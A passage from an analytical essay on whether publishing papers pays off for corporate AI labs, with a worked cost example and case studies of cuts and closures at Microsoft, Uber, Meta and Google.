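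Baviskar and colleagues report that companies that hire such graduates become 8% to 13% more productive. The estimates behind this range describe a company that doubles the number it has hired. The paper treats an estimate of 0.13 as a 13% gain, but in this type of model, doubling multiplies output by 2 to the power of 0.13, or about 1.09, so the gain is about 9%. The lowest estimate, 0.062, gives about 4%.

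Those effects are still large, but they come from employing people. A company that hires 50 of these graduates and forbids them to publish counts the same as one that hires 50 and encourages them to. The figure would help value publishing only if somebody knew how many more of these graduates a company attracts by letting them publish.

If permission to publish brought in 10% more researchers, the estimated elasticity of 0.10 were right and hiring caused the gain, output would rise by about 1%. For a company that adds $1 billion of value a year, that is $10 million. The 10% is invented, since nobody has a real number.

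The hires may also not be the cause of the gain. Companies that employed these graduates were already larger, more profitable and more research-intensive than others. Baviskar and colleagues compare each company with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between companies, but they acknowledge that companies expecting to grow may hire elite staff in advance. They also ran a test that followed companies from five years before their first AI patent to five years after it. This kind of test gives better evidence of cause and effect, but theirs provides little evidence about hiring because it was based on patents.

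They call the results preliminary because they are still tracing graduates in some subfields, including speech. The study also leaves out private companies, where many of the people who build the most advanced models have worked.

### A worked example

No study measures the return on publishing directly, so a company has to estimate it from its parts. For example, a company that would pay its researchers $100 million a year if it banned papers might want to know whether to allow them. All the figures in this example are assumptions, and only the 25% pay discount has research behind it, from Stern's survey of biologists.

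- **Pay:** researchers accept 25%, 10% or nothing less in return for being allowed to publish.
- **Staff time:** they spend 8% of their time writing papers, answering reviewers and attending conferences. At the pay they would get under a ban, that time is worth $8 million.
- **Rivals:** competitors' use of the papers costs the company $5 million a year in profit.
- **Everything else:** the company hires the same people either way, and gains nothing from reputation, outside help or better research.

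| | 25% discount | 10% discount | No discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on pay | $25 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Staff time on papers | −$8 million | −$8 million | −$8 million |
| Loss to rivals | −$5 million | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| **Net result** | **+$12 million** | **−$3 million** | **−$13 million** |
| Loss to rivals at which the company breaks even | $17 million | $2 million | None: it loses money even if rivals gain nothing |

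With these costs, the company breaks even if researchers accept 13% less pay to be able to publish. The median doctoral candidate in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, which is the same as accepting about 15% less to keep it. A company that saved 15% would come out about $2 million ahead, but that is too little to rely on when every other number is a guess.

The estimate of staff time may be too high. Aaron Hertzmann argues that writing a paper improves the research, so some of those hours would be worth paying for even if the paper were never published. If that were true of half the hours, the cost of publishing would fall to $4 million and the company would break even at a discount of 9%.

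The zero column is also more realistic than it looks, because a company that allows papers may still have to nearly match closed labs' pay to keep its researchers.

The largest uncertainty is the loss to rivals. A company that sells a language model to huge numbers of customers could lose far more than $5 million from a single paper about cutting its running costs. But the company saves on pay by letting researchers publish in general, while the loss may come from very few papers. If it published 100 papers a year and lost $40 million from rivals' use of them, $37 million of it from two papers, then publishing everything at a 25% discount on pay would lose the company $23 million overall. Holding back those two papers would produce a net gain of $14 million, if researchers still accepted the same discount.

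They might not, because the researchers who wrote those two papers are probably the ones the company most wants to keep. The company would also have to identify the two papers before releasing them, which Google failed to do with the transformer.

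## How research teams are defended when budgets are cut

When a company cuts costs, a research manager rarely has a reliable estimate of what the lab has earned, so they have to defend the lab with partial evidence, often at short notice. That evidence usually includes papers, but in the best-known cases a strong publication record did not stop the cuts.

### What a manager can argue

A manager can offer six main arguments for keeping a team. Each comes with something to count, and staff can inflate every count.

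| Argument | What the manager can count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Features shipped | Products that use the lab's work | The lab lists features to which it contributed little |
| Money saved | Lower computing bills after a change | Several teams claim the same saving |
| Patents | Applications, grants and licence income | Staff file weak patents that nobody will use |
| Recruits | New staff who name the lab as a reason for joining | Some would have come anyway |
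| Early warning | Dated memos that recommended a method before rivals adopted it | The manager shows only the predictions that came true |
| Reputation | Awards, citations and press coverage | One famous person may account for most of it |

Money saved is the most convincing defense of a research team because the finance department can check it against bills, but it is easy to overstate. If a lab finds a way to run a model that saves $30 million a year, and the lab, the engineers who installed the method and the team that runs the computers each claim the full amount, the company will seem to have saved $90 million. The value of the lab's work also depends on how long the company would otherwise have waited for the method. If a rival would have published it six months later, the lab's work was worth about $15 million.

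Counting shipped features can understate a lab's work, because successful projects tend to move to product teams. Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) developed the first two versions of the Llama language model before a product team took it over. By 2025, the lab's best-known success counted as another team's work, and the lab still had the projects that had not yet succeeded.

Early warning is the hardest to show with numbers, since the benefit may be a mistake that the company never made.

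### Why paper counts are a weak defence

A manager can count papers in an afternoon without asking any other team to confirm the figures. But the count measures activity, and researchers control it almost completely. A lab that publishes 30 papers a year can report 40 by splitting ten of them in two, without learning anything more. It can also put its researchers' names on papers that university partners mostly wrote, or send minor results to less selective venues. AI writing tools have made all of this easier.

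Even an honest count of papers can backfire, because a sceptical executive may see each one as something the company gave away. In *Why Industry Research Labs Should Publish*, Aaron Hertzmann recalls a company lawyer who balked at the idea of inventing something and immediately telling every competitor. A manager would do better with one traceable example, such as the Kinect engineers who found Microsoft's own experts through their papers. But one example can't show that the whole lab is worth its cost, and any manager will pick the best one.

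### Why Google paid for Google Brain

Hertzmann's essay links to a blunter one, Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* (2023), by a researcher whom Google laid off in January 2023. The researcher's team had applied machine learning to smell, which had little to do with Google's business. The researcher gives several reasons why Google funded such work, and argues that most of them had weakened by the time of the layoffs.

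Hiring was one reason to fund research teams. A company that needs several thousand machine-learning engineers can attract them by employing a few famous researchers, and the essay's author thinks the smell project was partly for show. When the company cuts its recruiting budget, it has less need for famous researchers to attract applicants.

Another reason was to stay ahead of competitors, who had needed five to ten years to produce good alternatives to earlier Google systems such as MapReduce. Google hoped TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, would give it a similar lead, but PyTorch, which came out of FAIR, overtook it within a few years.

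Google also published research to help whole fields grow. Better language processing helped Google more than most companies, because few others could put it in front of a billion users. The essay calls this the "catalyst theory" and says it almost certainly stopped applying to Google once OpenAI partnered with Microsoft, which could reach as many people.

The essay compares the last reason for keeping researchers to a retainer fee. Google kept experts who could drop their own research and respond when a competitor surprised the company. But experts may leave when the company cancels the projects they came for.

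The conditions that lead to cuts, slower hiring and close rivals, weaken these arguments but strengthen the argument that research saves money. Modern Descartes treats research that lowers the cost of training a model as directly profitable and needing no explanation. The essay also credits Brain with TensorFlow, the transformer and Google's specialised AI chips, all of which began as pure research and later made a lot of money. This strong record did not protect people working on other subjects.

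For some time, Google linked researchers' promotions to recognition from outside the company. The essay's author expected it to base promotions on "delivered business value" instead, which would make papers count for less in a researcher's career. The author had just lost a job, but had written most of the essay a month earlier and did not think Google was wrong to make the cut. Part of the smell work continued at Osmo, a start-up spun out of Google.

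### Xerox PARC and Interval Research

Both older labs Hertzmann describes had trouble pointing to products. In his version, when inventors at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) showed managers their computer with a graphical screen, the managers replied that their secretaries didn't need better typewriters.

Xerox sold photocopiers and had no product that needed such a screen. A lab's manager can therefore have an excellent invention but nothing to show the finance department. Xerox still kept PARC for decades, making it a subsidiary in 2002 and giving it to the non-profit institute SRI International in 2023.

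Interval Research, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded from 1992, had no parent company to use its inventions. Its management told researchers that anything less than ten years from the market was too short-term. Hertzmann saw many inspiring projects there in the summer of 1998, but the lab had little to show for them when it closed.

Hertzmann concludes that every successful company lab is in an "unstable equilibrium". If it ignores the company's needs, the company cuts it in the next downturn, and publishing papers doesn't prevent this. If it has to prove its usefulness every quarter, it stops doing long-term research.

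### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley, 2014

On 18 September 2014, Microsoft told the staff of its Silicon Valley research lab that the lab would close the next day, according to the Computing Research Association's post *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014).

The lab's publication record was outstanding. Its researchers worked on security, privacy, theory and distributed computing, which spreads a task over many machines. One of them, Leslie Lamport, had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, six months earlier. In 2013 six of them had won a best-paper award at a leading conference for Naiad, a system for processing streams of data.

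Microsoft closed a research lab while it was cutting 18,000 jobs. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter* reported that the company described the closure as a consolidation of its West Coast labs. Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, wrote that every part of the company had to take part in the reductions. A manager can't counter this reasoning by showing that the lab is good, because the company has already decided that every division must lose people.

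Accounts differ on how many people lost their jobs. Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014) counted 50 researchers, 15 of them in theory, and Lipton's *Microsoft Closes SVC* (2014) also put the direct losses at about 50. Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who had moved to Google, counted about 75. Both figures are under half a percent of the 18,000 job cuts.

Eleven other Microsoft labs stayed open, with more than 1,000 people. Shum described Microsoft Research as one of the few organisations in industry still doing "true academic-style open research".

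Closing its Silicon Valley lab damaged Microsoft's standing with professors. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reported that more than 30 computer scientists wrote to the company's research leaders in October. They warned that they could no longer recommend Microsoft's labs as highly to their students, and that some of those laid off might go most of a year without work because universities hire on an annual cycle.

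Welsh (2014) disagreed with the letter on both points. He wrote that nearby companies were already recruiting the researchers heavily and that Google's headquarters was off the same motorway exit. He also expected the closure to do little harm to Microsoft's recruiting, since it affected only a small part of the company's research staff. He asked why, if the Microsoft model worked so well, hardly any other company still used it.

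Welsh seems to have been right about jobs. Microsoft offered some researchers posts at its other labs, and Lamport stayed with the company. Four of the six Naiad authors moved to Google, where they helped write the main paper on TensorFlow. Google, a competitor, thus gained experienced researchers whom it could identify from their published papers. It is unknown whether Microsoft lost recruits.

### Uber AI Labs, 2020

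Uber founded its AI Labs in 2016 and closed them in May 2020. The lab had published work on neuroevolution, which improves neural networks through random changes and selection, and had released Pyro, free software for building statistical models.

Uber said it made the cuts to save money. Fortune (2020) reported that its rides business had fallen 80% in April because of the pandemic, and that it laid off 3,000 people after laying off about 3,700 earlier the same month. In a message to staff quoted in the same report, the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, wrote that the company had decided to "refocus our efforts on our core", which made research with a distant payoff an obvious thing to drop.

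The collapse in rides explains the timing of Uber AI Labs' closure better than the change of CEO does. Modern Descartes suggests that the lab existed only for prestige and that Khosrowshahi closed it after replacing Uber's founder, but Khosrowshahi had run the company since 2017 and kept the lab for almost three years.

Uber's AI lab was a small unit, separate from the company's self-driving car group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Uber lets 3,000 more employees go* (2020). The self-driving group survived the May cuts because it was far closer to a product than the lab was, but Uber agreed to sell it in December.

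Some of the work from Uber's AI lab continued after the lab closed because Uber had made it public. Pyro already belonged to a Linux Foundation project, so outsiders could keep developing it. In February 2021, nine months after the closure, *Nature* published the lab's research on Go-Explore, a method for solving hard video games. Kenneth Stanley, who had led much of the neuroevolution work, went to OpenAI.

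### Meta cuts FAIR, October 2025

FAIR could point to more results than either of those labs. Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun founded it in December 2013 to do open research. Besides Llama and PyTorch, it had produced FAISS, a widely used tool for searching large collections of data. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) reported that FAIR's work had also helped Facebook tag photos and detect hate speech.

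Meta's leaders said for years that FAIR was useful, but usually in general terms. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, told Fortune (2020) that the company had long avoided research with no direct link to a product, so creating the lab was a big change. LeCun came closest to claiming that the lab had repaid its cost. "You wouldn't be able to run Facebook without deep learning," he said in TechCrunch's *Where Facebook AI research moves next* (2018). He gave no figure, and his claim was about deep learning as a whole. Facebook could have used methods that others had published, though it would still have needed people who understood them.

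LeCun also told The Next Web (2020) that Facebook's ability to put research into its services multiplied the value of that research, and that rivals would struggle to use it to compete directly. This argument holds only if the company uses its research. In early 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that FAIR had been extremely successful at research, but that Meta had been less successful at turning the results into products.

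In 2025 Meta paid for another defence, *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers*, by the French consultancy Asterès. It used LinkedIn to trace 123 people who had passed through FAIR's Paris lab. Of the 42 doctoral students who had finished, 62% now worked outside Meta. Nine former members of the lab were at the French AI company Mistral, and six were at Google DeepMind's Paris office. Asterès presents this as a benefit to the Paris technology industry, which may impress French officials, but it looks like a record of training competitors' staff to somebody cutting Meta's budget. A better figure to show that person is that 85% of those who had joined as researchers or engineers were still at Meta.

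Meta moved the lab into its virtual-reality division in 2022 and combined it with the generative AI product team in January 2024. Many of the seven former Meta employees who spoke to Goldman said the lab had been slowly withering and got less computing power than the generative AI teams. LeCun replied that this was "a new beginning" in which the lab could concentrate on long-term work.

In the summer of 2025, Meta planned to make FAIR one of four groups in a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Huang reported in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*. Shortly before the cuts, Meta also began to require an extra review before FAIR could publish. Openness had once been an argument for the lab, but Huang and Weinberg reported that the company now wanted it to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

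On 22 October Meta confirmed that it was cutting about 600 jobs in FAIR, AI products and AI infrastructure, according to AP's *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025). It spared TBD Lab, the new team building its most advanced models, and kept hiring for it.

Meta's stated reason for the cuts was speed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a memo that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision" (Fortune, 2025). Saving money can't have been the main aim. If each of the 600 jobs cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, cutting them would save $600 million, less than 1% of the $72 billion Meta had promised to invest in AI that year. Proving that the lab had cut computing bills would not have answered Wang's complaint about slow decisions.

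Publishing doesn't explain who lost their jobs at Meta, either, since the cuts also reached product and infrastructure teams, which were much closer to revenue. The spared team was working on the chief executive's current priority. FAIR survived in a smaller form, and Meta encouraged the affected staff to apply for other jobs in the company. Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, announced that he and several of his team had been laid off.

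### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He resigned, so his departure is evidence of how the changes affected the lab's most famous scientist, and it should not be counted among the 600 job cuts.

He told the *Financial Times*, in an interview summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, that product teams had passed over new ideas from research in favour of safe, proven ones, and that staying had become "politically difficult". He also disagreed with Meta's bet on large language models, which he considers a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Wang had become his boss that summer. The extra publication review was only one of his complaints.

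LeCun still defended the lab in the post announcing his exit, calling its effect on Meta and on the field "spectacular" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*). Meta planned to be a partner of his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, so it may still benefit from research it no longer wanted to run itself. By March 2026 the start-up had raised more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026), and Meta's former vice-president for Europe had joined it as chief operating officer. LeCun's published work and fame could attract that money, but they had not kept his ideas in Meta's products.

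Meta's cuts grew much larger in 2026. In the spring it cut 10% of its workforce, about 8,000 jobs, and moved another 7,000 employees to different work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). It had also considered shrinking some teams by up to 60% and giving their work to AI, but cancelled a second round of layoffs when its AI agents fell short (Stan, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, 2026). A manager in that position has to show both that the work is worth doing and that people do it better than software.

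### Google DeepMind moves closer to Google, August 2026

A company can also absorb a lab without closing it. When Demis Hassabis became chairman of Google DeepMind in August 2026, Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. One called the change a small step in a longer trend. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis had taken on a larger role in science and long-term strategy, that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that much of its leadership would stay in London.

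The lab had published some of the most admired research in AI, including AlphaFold, but had recently struggled with products. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and an engineer said Google usually responds to such problems by reorganising and by shifting computing power and priorities. Google did not present the change as a budget cut, and well-known researchers had been leaving for other reasons.

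Absorption is harder to judge than closure because the research doesn't stop on a specific date. Outsiders could check whether DeepMind is publishing fewer papers on subjects far from Gemini, but the publishing limits of 2025 would also reduce the number.

### Has publishing protected any lab?

None of the companies above said it spared a lab because of the lab's papers. Shum came closest when he cited Microsoft's commitment to fundamental research, but he was writing to angry academics, and the lab he had just closed shared that commitment. The 11 surviving labs published in much the same way as the closed one, so publishing can't explain which lab Microsoft closed.

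These cases are a biased sample. A closure makes the news, especially when the staff are well known, but nobody reports that a manager talked the finance department out of a cut. If papers saved seven labs out of ten and the other three closed, the public would hear mainly about the three. Labs with few publications may also close without anyone outside noticing, which would make famous labs seem to close more often than they do.

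Some people inside the companies think the cuts are part of a cycle. A former FAIR researcher told Goldman that companies keep exploratory teams because they will need new ideas once the current ones run out. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta laid off in 2022, disagreed. He said companies that want fundamental research should give universities unrestricted money and keep their own researchers close to product teams. This would end the need to defend such labs, but it would also leave companies with fewer people able to recognise useful results from outside.

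A fair test of whether publishing protects research teams from cuts would start with every company that published at a leading AI conference in, say, 2015, and check which still had a research lab ten years later. It would compare frequent publishers with companies of similar size and profit that published less. It would also need a rule for labs like DeepMind and FAIR, which kept their names while their parent companies changed the labs' purpose.
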